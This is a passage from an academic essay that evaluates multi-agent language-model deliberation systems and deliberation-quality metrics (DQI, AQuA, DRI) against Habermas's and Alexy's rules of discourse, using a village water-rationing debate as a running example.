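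The reason for omitting the absence of power as a condition is weaker. Hiding a manager's title may stop other agents from deferring to it, but the person who draws the graph can still give the manager the last word. The reason for omitting accountability holds only if the agents' output is advice to a human, but in some later designs the agents vote. On sincerity, Ashkinaze and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as the earlier argument about role-playing agents, but in a single sentence.

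The first-generation instruction on reasons also goes beyond the rules Habermas adopted. Rule 3.2c allows speakers to express their attitudes, desires and needs, and none of the numbered rules gives such contributions less weight than others. The instruction builds in the preference for dispassionate argument that Young and Sanders criticized. The second-generation instruction is more favorable to the widow's story about fetching water after dark, but the agents still have to decide how much weight to give it. A user of Plurals chooses between the two generations before the debate begins, without any input from the agents.

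Ashkinaze and colleagues tested one pair of instructions by having agents debate 30 ballot measures, such as a proposal to repeal Washington State's climate law. In one condition they prompted the agents to give more weight to rational arguments, and in the other to value emotional forms of communication. Twenty people recruited online each read ten pairs of final responses and tried to pick the one in each pair that followed a given instruction. They were right 89 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

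The instruction therefore changed how the agents wrote. The test did not measure whether they weighed reasons differently or argued better, and an agent can tell a touching story while ignoring the stories other agents tell. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test the other instructions separately, and they acknowledge that some may have no effect. They also noticed during development that models kept to their personas better when told not to be "overly polite", so an instruction to respect every viewpoint may make models keep to their personas less well.

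Their other experiments with human participants did not use the instructions in the table. These experiments tested whether simulated focus groups could produce ideas that appeal to a chosen audience. Conservatives preferred a simulated conservative focus group's ideas for a solar panel company to the model's unaided ideas in 88 percent of trials. Liberals preferred the focus group's ideas for charter schools in 69 percent of trials and for homeless shelters in 66 percent. A company could find this useful, but writing a description to appeal to a chosen audience is strategic action in Habermas's sense.

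### Who gets the floor

Rule 3.2 permits everyone to speak, and Habermas read it as guaranteeing everyone an equal opportunity to do so. Designers have to choose between the permission and the guarantee when they decide how an agent gets a turn.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of speaker to the model. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" for stringing words together by probability without understanding them. Musi and colleagues accept that models are parrots of a sort but want them to help users think critically. Drawing on argumentation theory, they say a reasonable parrot should give arguments that fit the context (relevance), provide evidence for its claims (responsibility) and keep the conversation open (freedom).

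Their prompt has one model play four parrots. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. The parrots have no fixed order or number of turns. The model is prompted to let all four speak without overwhelming the user, who may end the conversation at any time.

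In the sample conversations, the user wants to persuade his parents to buy him a new smartphone because all his friends have one. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave every parrot a turn, whereas Llama 3.1 used only the Socratic and Cynical ones. Because the samples are short, Llama might have brought in the others later. A loop over the four names would have guaranteed each parrot a turn, but it would also have made parrots speak when they had nothing to add. Musi and colleagues offer these conversations as illustrations and do not test whether users come to reason better. Their design does keep the human user at the center of the discussion, as the one who has to be convinced.

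Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, regulate the floor more closely. In their system, engineering and science students discuss the ethics of a technology together with several GPT-4o agents and a moderator agent. The discussion follows Judgment Call, a workshop game in which participants identify the people a technology affects, write reviews from those people's point of view, pick out the problems and look for solutions. Except during the writing of reviews, each stage has the following phases:

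1. For 90 seconds, anyone may contribute ideas.
2. Participants who want to say more get the floor one at a time, with no time limit.
3. Participants who want to ask a question get the floor, and then one participant gets the floor to respond.
4. The second and third phases alternate until the time for the stage runs out, and the group wraps up.

The third phase resembles rule 3.2a together with Alexy's duty to give reasons on request, because the system reserves a turn for the answer. The lack of a time limit on turns is harder to reconcile with equal opportunity. A stage lasts 10 to 15 minutes, so a student who talks for five minutes takes that time from everyone else.

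For the reviews, each participant receives a random role, a value to defend and a stance, so students, like the agents, may have to argue for things they do not believe. This would break rule 2.1 in a discourse, but it suits a class in which students practice seeing a problem from other people's positions. Seo and colleagues tried the system with 45 undergraduates and report that it increased their sensitivity to ethical issues.

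*Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's wish to speak from the opportunity to do so. The program simulates a town hall meeting as a series of short intervals. In each interval, every agent reads the discussion and updates a private record, the program selects one speaker, and all the agents receive what that speaker says. The record contains the agent's reasoning, its current opinion, and numerical ratings of how far the others contradict the agent, how much tension this causes, how hostile the group seems, and how much the agent risks isolation by speaking. The agent then chooses a strategy, such as defending its view, qualifying it or staying silent.

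The program can select speakers in two ways. In rotation, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In "willing" mode, they apply to speak, and the program chooses the applicant with the shortest thinking time, which each agent estimates for itself in seconds. Rotation comes closer to Habermas's equal opportunity, while willing mode implements rule 3.2 only as a permission. An agent that tended to give low estimates would speak more often, whatever the quality of its contributions. If nobody applies, the program either makes a randomly chosen agent speak or lets the silence stand, depending on a further setting.

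Yang and colleagues ran the simulation on a proposal to make solar panels compulsory. When an agent's score for contradiction and tension rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its odds of wanting to speak were about 4.3 times as high. When its score for hostility and isolation rose by the same amount, those odds fell to about a quarter of what they had been. Among agents that wanted to speak, neither score made much difference to which ones got a turn, but the turn-taking rule did. Their odds of getting a turn were about 3.3 times as high in willing mode as in rotation.

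The first two results are less informative than they look because the model may simply be filling in the record consistently. The same model rates the risk of isolation and decides whether to speak, in a format that Yang and colleagues built around theories of why people keep quiet. Yang and colleagues do not present the scores as validated measures of human psychology. The result about turn-taking depends less on what the scores mean. In the public transcript, an agent that wanted to object but never got a turn looks the same as an agent that had no objection.

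An experimenter could also use the private record to test an agent's candor. But the program gives the speaker this record when the speaker writes its speech, so some agreement between the two is built in. Yang and colleagues also aim to reproduce ordinary meetings, including the fear of isolation, which a designer trying to implement rule 3.3 would want to remove.

### Agents with assigned convictions

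Giving everyone a turn accomplishes little if no one can change their mind. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a program for debates between agents that each represent a moral theory or a stakeholder group. Each persona has a file that lists its main principle, typical questions, decision criteria and style of argument, as well as "forbidden moves", which are actions or lines of reasoning that the persona avoids.

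These persona files keep a Kantian from sounding like everyone else, but they fit badly with rule 3.2b, which lets everyone introduce any assertion. If a file forbade its persona to weigh one life against several, the persona would have to break character to do so, whatever the other side argued.

ADEPT debates have opening statements, rebuttals and a secret ballot on a fixed list of options. Zohny's test case was a hospital system with 32 ventilators for 58 patients. Two panels of six personas considered four rules for allocating the ventilators. Both panels included a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist. The first also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. For the second, Zohny replaced those two with a legal adviser and a deontologist, who judges acts by duties.

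Both panels gave four votes to the same rule, which ranks patients by their chances of survival and breaks ties with a weighted lottery. Three of the four continuing members voted differently in the second debate. (According to Zohny's abstract, all four changed their final positions, but the disability-rights advocate chose the same option both times.) The nurse and the consequentialist had first supported a rule that allowed doctors to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, but they abandoned it in the second debate after the new members attacked it on legal and moral grounds.

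Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can change the result. That is plausible, but he ran each panel only once, with the model at a setting that lets its answers vary, so the first panel might have voted differently on a second run.

The consequentialist's change of mind at least looks like learning. In the first debate it estimated that moving ventilators would save six to nine more people. In the second it also counted lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust, and reached the opposite conclusion. But the program never required the agent to show where its figures came from. And because the ballot follows the rebuttals, nobody can question a figure that first appears in a rebuttal or in the explanation of a vote.

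The fixed options also limit the debate. In the first debate, the nurse proposed a combination of rules with a longer trial of treatment, and the disability-rights advocate proposed new survival scores. They could argue for these ideas but not vote for them. Zohny kept the options fixed so that the two debates would differ only in their participants. In a discourse about a norm, the same restriction could exclude the one version that everybody would accept.

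### Labeled moves and forced decisions

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, brings back something like the moves of a dialogue game. The agents write in English, but they must label each contribution as one of 14 "typed epistemic acts", such as PROPOSE, CHALLENGE, BRIDGE (connect two positions), GROUND (support a point with evidence) and UPDATE (revise one's own view). An agent also has to name the contribution it is responding to and its purpose. If the output lacks the required form, the program rejects it and prompts the agent again.

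This lets the program distinguish a challenge from a proposal, but only by the label. An agent can label a remark GROUND and fill it with confident assertions, and it will pass a check on form alone. In the Pleadings Game, by contrast, the program could check whether an argument's conclusion was the claim it was supposed to support.

Four agents with different tasks take part. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer suggests possibilities, the Challenger looks for weaknesses, and the Integrator combines ideas. Each one first submits a private proposal, so that no early speaker can set the direction for the rest. The program groups the proposals into at most five options, and the agents challenge and revise them. Then each agent *d* gives each remaining option *o* a score *s* on every criterion *k*, and the program computes a total:

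Total(*o*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ Σ_d *s*(*d*, *o*, *k*) · *c*_d · *e*_d · *f*_d

Here *w* is the weight of the criterion, *c* is the agent's confidence, *e* is the strength of its evidence, and *f* is how well the agent's expertise fits the criterion. Suppose two agents apply one criterion, and *w*, *e* and *f* all equal 1. The first agent has a confidence of 0.9 and gives option A 9 points and option B 5. The second has a confidence of 0.5 and gives A 2 points and B 9. B would win by 14 to 11 if confidence were ignored, but weighting by confidence makes A win by 9.1 to 9.0. A confident agent can outweigh a hesitant one, although nothing in the rules of discourse gives confident speakers more influence. The weights of the criteria raise the same problem as the ranking of autonomy and life in the dispute over assisted dying, since someone has to set them before the program can compute a winner.

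The discussion ends when one option leads by a set margin, one option has enough supporters, or nobody has a blocking objection. An option with a clear lead can therefore win even if an agent considers it unacceptable, which falls far short of the joint acceptance that principle U requires. If none of these conditions holds after two rounds, the program decides by a fixed procedure, as it did in 51 percent of sessions.

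The result comes with a list of unresolved objections, a minority report and a description of what would justify reopening the question. This part of the design is closer to Habermas's view that any actual agreement remains open to new objections. Prakash claims only that the process will end and be fair, not that its result will be true or the best available.

He compared the full system with simpler ones on 45 tasks, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. The full system averaged 8.24, an unstructured debate 7.75, and a single agent 8.84. When the five routine tasks were excluded, the full system beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points. It did best on tasks where each perspective held only part of the information, scoring 9.56 against the single agent's 9.25. It used about 62 times as much text as the single agent.

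When Prakash removed the labels from the moves but kept the stages, the average score was 8.32, which is not significantly different from the 8.24 with labels. The comparison is rough because the version without labels ran on only 25 of the 45 tasks, but it gives no reason to think that the labels improved the decisions. Few of the tasks depended on a moral norm, and a high score for a software design is little evidence of whether the people affected by a rule could accept it.

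### What a program can enforce

The designs suggest three classes of rule. A program can enforce a rule if it can detect every violation without understanding what anyone said. For example, it can give each agent a turn, cut off a speech after 150 words, draw the order at random, remove names and reserve a turn for objections. The designer can only request compliance in the prompt if a rule concerns the speaker's attitude, such as sincerity or openness to other people's reasons. If a rule concerns what a message means, somebody has to judge whether the message breaks it.

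Most of the numbered rules fall into more than one class:

| Rule | What a program can enforce | What a prompt can only request | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 No self-contradiction | Nothing, in ordinary English | Consistency | Whether two statements conflict |
| 1.2 Like cases alike | Nothing | Applying one's own reasons to similar cases | Which similarities are relevant |
| 1.3 Same meanings | That all agents receive the same definitions | Keeping to the definitions | Whether a speaker has changed the meaning |
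| 2.1 Sincerity | Nothing | Faithful representation of the role | Whether later statements fit earlier ones |
| 2.2 Reasons for changing the subject | That a form has a space for the reason | Giving a real reason | Whether the subject has changed |
| 3.1 Access | A place for every agent on the list | Nothing | Who belongs on the list |
| 3.2 Equal speech | Turns, length limits and reserved replies | Using the turn to raise what matters | Whether a reply answers the question |
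| 3.3 No coercion | No interruptions, private threats or visible names | Not intimidating others | Whether a remark is a threat |

Rules 3.1 and 3.2 belong mainly to the first class, rule 2.1 to the second, and the logical rules and rule 2.2 to the third. Parts of rule 3.3 fall into each class, but its ban on internal coercion fits none of them. Training may have made an agent agreeable or left it without the words for an objection, and neither a turn to speak nor an instruction corrects that.

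The class of a rule also depends on the medium. The Pleadings Game could enforce rule 1.1, within limits, but a debate in English needs a judge to enforce it. Designers can automate the decision by using another language model as the judge, but it is still a judgment that the participants could dispute.

An experiment with Plurals shows that instructions in a prompt can be unreliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed moderators running on GPT-4o to reject a task if and only if it conflicted with a given value. The moderators made the intended decision in 91 percent of 360 trials, but those told to avoid all physical harm accepted 28 of the 90 tasks they should have rejected. One of these tasks was about the mental benefits of sleep deprivation, so some of the errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, but a 150-word limit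 set in code does not depend on the model.

Enforceable rules can also conflict. Hiding names keeps agents from deferring to one another, but rule 3.2c gives the widow the right to explain what she needs, and she can hardly do that without revealing that she lives at the end of the channel.

### A protocol for five agents and two rounds

Suppose a designer wants to simulate a debate about the norm that every household must cut its water use by the same percentage in a drought. Five agents represent an upstream farmer, a downstream farmer, an orchard grower, a widow at the end of the channel and an advocate for the village's children. A sixth adjudicates. The protocol below combines features of the systems above with Alexy's rules.

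| Line | What happens | Rule | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each agent receives its role, the proposed norm, and definitions of "drought" and "household" | 1.3, in part | Program |
| 2 | The prompt asks each agent to represent its role faithfully, give reasons, and change its position if the others' reasons are better | 2.1, as faithful representation only | Prompt |
| 3 | The program replaces names with random letters and allows no private messages between agents | 3.3, external coercion | Program |
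| 4 | Each agent writes an opening statement of up to 150 words before seeing any of the others | 3.1, 3.2b, 3.2c | Program |
| 5 | Round 1: in random order, each agent may write up to 150 words and question one assertion, or pass | 3.1, 3.2 | Program |
| 6 | After a question, the author of the assertion has up to 100 words to reply | 3.2a | Program |
| 7 | On its turn, an agent may flag a message as contradictory, unclear, off topic or unfair to a similar case. The adjudicator decides, with reasons, and the author may restate the message once | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.2 | Judge |
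| 8 | Round 2: the agents repeat lines 5 to 7 in reverse order, and each may propose an amended norm | 3.2b | Program |
| 9 | Each agent says privately whether someone in its role could accept each version's consequences for everyone, and why | Principle U, in part | Prompt |
| 10 | The program reports an agreement only if all five accept the same version. Otherwise it lists the remaining objections | Principle U, joint acceptance | Program |

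The debate has at most 30 messages, apart from the adjudicator's decisions and any restatements. There are five openings, two rounds of up to five speeches and five replies each, and five final answers. Since the order of speakers may influence the outcome, line 8 reverses it in round 2, so that every agent's average position is third. A second random draw would not ensure this, because the same agent would go first in both rounds in one debate out of five.

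The right to question others and the right to equal time cannot both hold without exception. The protocol allows more words to agents who are questioned more. If the other four agents all question the upstream farmer in round 1, he may write 150 words on his own turn and 400 in reply. A designer could cap the total at 150, but then some questions would go unanswered.

Suppose the widow asks the upstream farmer how he knows that equal cuts will leave everyone enough water. He uses his 100 words to describe how well his family has maintained the channel. The program records that he has replied, and the debate moves on unless another agent flags the reply as off topic. In round 2, the orchard grower proposes that the cuts apply only to water above a guaranteed minimum for each household. All five agents privately accept this version, and the program reports an agreement.

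No line checks whether an agent believes what it wrote, so rule 2.1 is not implemented in the sense Habermas intended. No line addresses internal coercion either. The upstream agent may have accepted the minimum because the widow's argument convinced it or because its training inclined it to agree, and its private answer could read the same in both cases. Rule 3.1 applies only to the five roles the designer thought of, so a fisherman downstream who would be ruined by the amended norm has no turn in which to object.

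The symmetry conditions of 1973 go further than the numbered rules, and the protocol fails to meet two of them. Participants should have an equal chance to continue a discussion, but the protocol ends discussion after two rounds even if somebody has a new objection. The designer could add conditions for reopening it, as Prakash does. Participants should also be equally able to command and refuse one another, both in the meeting and in their lives outside it. The agents have no lives outside the meeting, and the farmers they represent may still owe money to the owner of the sluice.

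The program also has no line that identifies the better argument. Each agent decides for itself in line 9 which reasons to accept, and the program only counts the answers. The designer could add an eleventh line in which the adjudicator names a winner, but would first have to give the adjudicator a standard for comparing arguments, and the five agents might not agree on that standard.

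## Experiments that add deliberative norms to the prompt

Line 2 of the protocol for the water debate is an instruction to every agent to give reasons and to change its position if the others have better reasons. Agents given such an instruction may write more considerate speeches but still reach the same conclusions as they would without it. To find out, an experimenter can run the same debates with and without the norms in the prompt, and measure separately how the agents talk and how the discussion affects their views.

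The most direct experiment of this kind uses DelibSim, a program that simulates citizens' assemblies. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 runs with groups of five agents. Flechtner scored the agents' speeches with AQuA, an automated measure derived from the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), and their views with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI).

### Scoring speeches

The political scientist Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the DQI in 2003 for coding parliamentary debates. As Liu (2026) explains in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, it turns Habermas's discourse ethics into scores on six dimensions of a single speech:

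| Dimension | What a coder looks for |
|---|---|
| Participation | Whether the speaker can speak freely |
| Level of justification | How fully the speaker supports a claim with reasons |
| Content of justification | Whether the reasons appeal to one group's interests or to the common good |
| Respect for groups | How the speaker treats the people a proposal affects |
| Counterarguments | Whether the speaker answers the other side's reasons |
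| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker offers a compromise |

On the justification scale Liu uses, an orchard grower who only says that the village must exempt orchards scores 0. He gets 1 if he adds that anything else would be wrong, and 2 if he explains that dead trees take ten years to replace. He gets 3 if he links several premises, for example by adding how many families live off the orchards.

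The DQI has no score for sincerity, and it goes beyond Alexy's rules by ranking appeals to the common good highest. A widow who states her own household's needs is using her right under rule 3.2c, but she scores lower than a neighbor who makes the same demand in the name of the village. Liu dropped the common-good dimension partly because theorists dispute this ranking.

Behrendt and colleagues automated this kind of coding in 2024. Their program, AQuA, uses small language models trained on German online comments to detect 20 features, such as justification, respect and sarcasm. It combines them into a single score, which Flechtner reports on a scale from 0 to 4. A polite speech with poor reasons can therefore get the same score as a rude speech with good reasons. Also in 2024, the workshop paper *Towards Deliberating Agents* adapted a deliberation quality index to simulated policy discussions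 and added measures of how believable the agents were.

### Language models as coders

Newer language models can apply a written coding scheme without special training. Liu had four of them code 200 speeches from House of Commons debates on public safety and compared their scores with those of two trained human coders, one of whom was Liu. The figures below are Gwet's AC1, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly.

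| Dimension | Between the two people | Between the models and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The models agreed with Liu almost as well as the second person did. For counterarguments, that is a low standard, since the two people often disagreed with each other. The coding is therefore least reliable for counterarguments, which an experimenter would most need to measure because answering the other side most clearly distinguishes a discussion from a series of monologues. Liu suspects that the wording of the coding scheme is more to blame than the models.

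Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) tested freely downloadable models on a broader set of qualities, including emotion and storytelling. They then used the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost to code 64,223 German comments about climate change. They report that language models can reliably detect these qualities, although speakers often signal them only indirectly. Such a model could at least detect that the widow is telling a story.

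Models are less trustworthy when they grade their own output. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol debate policy questions from Korean surveys. GPT-6-sol gave the speeches 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while models from other companies gave them 1.95. Jang and colleagues therefore used only the other companies' models as judges.

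Even accurate scores cannot show that agents held a discussion, in any sense that mattered to Habermas, if agents can earn them without hearing one another. Jang and colleagues also ran "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke as often as in the debate but saw only its own earlier speeches. The monologues scored at least as high as the debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for debates in which some did.

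### Scoring a group's reasons and preferences together

The DRI uses participants' opinions from before and after the discussion, not their speeches. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, start from the idea that people who have reasoned well together understand how their reasons bear on the options. They may still disagree about what to do, but any two people's policy preferences should differ about as much as their views of the issue do.

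Participants rate some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. For every pair of participants, one computes two Spearman correlations, which compare the orders in which two people place the same items. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. If *C* stands for a person's ratings and *P* for the ranking of policies, Flechtner gives the index as

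DRI = 1 − (2/*n*ₚ) Σ |ρ(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − ρ(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all *n*ₚ pairs. In words, one takes the gap between the two correlations for each pair, averages the gaps, doubles the average and subtracts it from 1.

Suppose three people from the valley rate four statements from 1 to 7 and rank three rules for a drought, with 1 as the best:

| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Widow |
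|---|---|---|---|
| Every household needs a guaranteed minimum | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Orchards take longer to replace than wheat | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Families who dug the channels have a prior claim | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| A rule should be easy to check | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Rank of:* equal cuts | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Rank of:* cuts only above a minimum | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| *Rank of:* smaller cuts for older claims | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The widow cares most about a guaranteed minimum but ranks the rule that contains one last, because she has misread it as a cap on what she may draw. The correlations are:

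| Pair | Considerations | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream and downstream farmers | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Upstream farmer and widow | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Downstream farmer and widow | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

The average gap is 2.6/3, or about 0.87, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.87 = −0.73. After somebody explains the rule to the widow in the discussion, she ranks the minimum first, equal cuts second and the older claims last. Her policy correlations become −1 with the upstream farmer and 1 with the downstream farmer. Both of her gaps shrink to 0.2, and the DRI rises to 0.73. The upstream farmer has not changed his mind, and he and the downstream farmer still rank the policies in opposite orders.

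Flechtner states that the index runs from −1 to 1, but his formula can produce lower values. If two people rate every statement alike but rank the policies in opposite orders, the gap is 2 and the DRI is 1 − 4 = −3. If five people share the same ratings but three rank the policies one way and two the opposite way, six of the ten pairs have a gap of 2 and the DRI is −1.4.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe the gap as a pair's distance from the diagonal on a plot of the two correlations. That distance is the same difference divided by √2, which does not imply a minimum of −1 either. They say random answers produce a score near 0 and treat a strongly negative score as a hypothetical extreme, so the error would affect few real groups. The error does not change the size of a gain.

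In a study of 19 forums, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose in 16. The score of a citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest in Queensland rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, two groups that deliberated improved, but a control group that only answered the surveys did not. Participants answered in private, which gave them little reason to feign agreement.

The DRI does not measure whether policies are good, so it cannot show that a norm is justified. If everyone in the valley sincerely believed that older estates deserve more water and ranked the rules accordingly, the group could score a perfect 1. Five copies of a program that gave identical answers would also score 1, even before any discussion.

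### The three conditions

DelibSim put its agents through surveys from 12 real citizens' assemblies, on subjects such as climate policy, health care and urban planning. Flechtner compared three conditions:

- **No deliberation:** the agents answer the survey twice.
- **Basic prompt:** between the surveys, the agents hear that they are in a citizens' assembly on the topic and should deliberate.
- **Normative prompt:** the agents receive the basic prompt and a list of deliberative norms.

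In the two conditions with deliberation, agents spoke in random order, once in each of two rounds, and could read everything said so far. The experiment tested 11 model configurations drawn from five families: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Some configurations used extended reasoning, and two mixed agents from different families. Each configuration was run 5 times on each of 12 topics in each of 3 conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs.

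The normative prompt tells agents to be respectful, reasoned and authentic, to avoid force in their language, and to express their views with reasons. It also asks them to aim at the common good, engage with the others' arguments and look for a shared understanding and the best solutions, without rushing to a consensus or averaging their positions. It covers Alexy's numbered rules unevenly:

| Rule | Normative prompt | Turn-taking code |
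|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.3 Consistency, like cases, same meanings | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2.1 Sincerity | Be authentic | Nothing |
| 2.2 Reasons for changing the subject | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3.1 Access | Nothing | Five agents, chosen by the experimenter |
| 3.2a Questioning | Engage with others' arguments | No reserved reply |
| 3.2b and c Assertions, attitudes and needs | Express your viewpoints | One turn per round |
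| 3.3 No coercion | No force in language | No interruptions |

The prompt omits all the logical rules and never tells agents that they may question any assertion. If one agent applied a principle to orchards but not to vineyards, another would have to object without being instructed to. The instruction to aim at the common good comes from the DQI tradition and has no counterpart in the numbered rules. Because the code assigned turns under both prompts, comparing the prompts would test only their wording.

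### What changed

For comparison, Flechtner used the human participants' surveys from the same 12 assemblies, and speeches from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, for AQuA.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 (normative prompt) | 0.099 |
| Diversity of opinions before discussion | About 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 (normative), +0.37 (basic) | −1.21 |

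The agents' written contributions scored about as well on AQuA as people's spoken ones. Under the normative prompt, the agents' DRI rose by 0.029, roughly 30 percent of the human gain. Because the DRI doubles the average gap between a pair's two correlations, this means the average gap shrank by about 0.015, compared with 0.05 for people. The gain under the basic prompt was smaller, and Flechtner could not reliably distinguish it from zero.

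Flechtner's results do not show that the norms made the difference, because he compares each prompt with no deliberation, not with the other prompt. The interval for the effect of the normative prompt runs from −0.004 to 0.076 and that for the basic prompt from −0.011 to 0.057, so the two mostly overlap. The difference between an effect that passes a statistical test and a slightly smaller one that fails it may be due to chance. He also pools the AQuA scores of the two prompts, so we cannot tell from the score of 2.94 whether the norms improved the speeches.

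The results therefore give some evidence that discussing a topic under the normative prompt changes agents' answers more than taking the survey twice does. They give much weaker evidence that stating the norms changes answers more than an instruction to deliberate alone.

### One effect, two statistical answers

Using a permutation test, Flechtner finds an effect of the normative prompt (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons), although the interval for that effect includes zero. These results can differ because the test and the interval are used to answer different questions.

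The permutation test treats the 12 topics as fixed. It repeatedly shuffles the labels "normative" and "no deliberation" among the runs within each topic and recalculates the average difference between the two conditions. If the labels didn't matter, the real difference would be similar to a typical shuffled one, but it was larger than nearly all of them. Each topic had 55 runs per condition, so the test could detect even a small average effect despite the variation between runs.

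The interval comes from a bootstrap that treats the 12 topics as a sample. The computer draws 12 topics from this set, allowing repeats, so one topic may appear three times and another not at all. It computes the average effect for that draw, then repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these averages indicates how much the result might have changed if Flechtner had studied other topics.

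The average effect might have been quite different with other topics. The largest effect, about 0.24, came from a question about replacing a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Because every topic had the same number of runs, that topic alone accounts for about 0.02 of the average of 0.029, and the other 11 average only about 0.01. Roughly a third of the draws leave out Fremantle. So the normative prompt probably had an effect on average across these 12 topics, but they are too few and too varied to show that it would have one on another 12.

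The effect was negative on some ethically contested topics, including Swiss health care reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that deliberation between agents works on tractable questions and fails where values conflict, which would be a problem for simulating discourse about norms. However, none of the single-topic results remained significant after correction for testing 12 topics. People also find complex questions harder, and Niemeyer and colleagues found that groups coped less well with complexity if they had not first built up trust and shared norms.

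### Agents that begin alike

Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' standardized survey answers. By this measure, agents started out about a third as far apart as people did. He considers this the experiment's most serious failure, because deliberation is supposed to bring different perspectives together.

Some of the similarity came from the setup. In most groups, all five agents ran on the same model and received the same first survey, with the setting for random variation at zero, so one would expect similar answers. The two mixed groups are more informative because they contained models from different companies, and they still reached a distance of only about 9.5.

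The agents' similarity also complicates the other results. If two agents already agree on nearly all the considerations and policies, both correlations are high and discussion can do little to narrow the gap between them. The small gain in DRI may partly reflect that. Agents that start close together also have more room to drift apart than to converge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that people who deliberated moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others, while the control groups consistently converged. A change of +0.26 is therefore not by itself a sign of inhuman reasoning.

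Flechtner ran a pilot with personas, covering 60 deliberations on two models, to separate the effect of the models from that of their identical instructions. He sorted the human participants in three of the assemblies into five clusters by their considerations, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each of the five agents one description. Diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve (−0.058, within the range of chance). The agents came to agree more on considerations (+0.066), while their agreement on policies hardly changed (−0.008). Among the human participants, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies.

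Flechtner takes this to mean that agents adjust their values to fit their preferred policies, whereas people do the opposite, but the figures don't establish this. Agents could agree more about considerations because they have picked up one another's arguments, rather than to defend a policy. If they had been fitting their values to their policies, one might have expected the DRI to rise. The prompt also told each agent to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in the discussion and both surveys, which gave them little encouragement to change their minds.

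The clusters may explain why the agents were more diverse than people. In the assembly on energy, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 participants, and each got one agent. The one participant in the smallest cluster therefore had as much representation as the 14 in the largest. This is a reasonable way to include every outlook in a debate, but it does not reproduce the assembly.

### Other explanations for the results

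The normative prompt contains at least eight instructions, and they may work against one another. Asking for the best solutions could encourage agents to settle on one, while warning them against premature consensus could keep them disagreeing. If the overall effect is near zero, a helpful instruction and a harmful one might be cancelling each other out.

How participants receive the norms may matter as well. Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish forums in which organizers brief people on the norms from forums in which participants work out their own. People who write their own norms usually arrive at much the same ones, such as respect and reciprocity, but writing them raised the DRI more than any other feature of the forums. In Uppsala, a group that wrote its own norms improved more than a group that was only briefed, although the first group had also received mindfulness training. The normative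 prompt resembles a briefing. Letting agents write their own norms would be easy to test, but it might not help them, because people may feel bound by a rule they made together while agents may just have more text to read.

The second survey in DelibSim also showed each agent its earlier answers before asking it to update them, which may have led agents to change their answers less. When Jang and colleagues gave agents a starting position without stating it in the debate, about half changed sides, but far fewer did when a single line reminded them of the position. In a separate test, 81 to 93 percent of agents switched sides when they read an opposing argument that supposedly came from their own previous turn. Agents therefore seem to give great weight to views presented as their own. Comparing the results with those of agents that did not deliberate would remove this bias only if it were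 equally strong in both conditions.

The human benchmark for AQuA also has problems. Europolis was a different event from the 12 assemblies and covered different topics. Its speeches were spoken aloud, with hesitations and repetitions, whereas AQuA was trained on written comments, which the agents' prose resembles more closely. *The Deliberative Deficit* treats the scores of 2.94 and 2.98 as comparable because the difference narrowly failed a significance test (p = 0.052 after correction), but that doesn't show that they are equal. The comparison supports the claim that the agents' speeches had the features AQuA measures, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents would have performed as well as the human participants in one of the assemblies.

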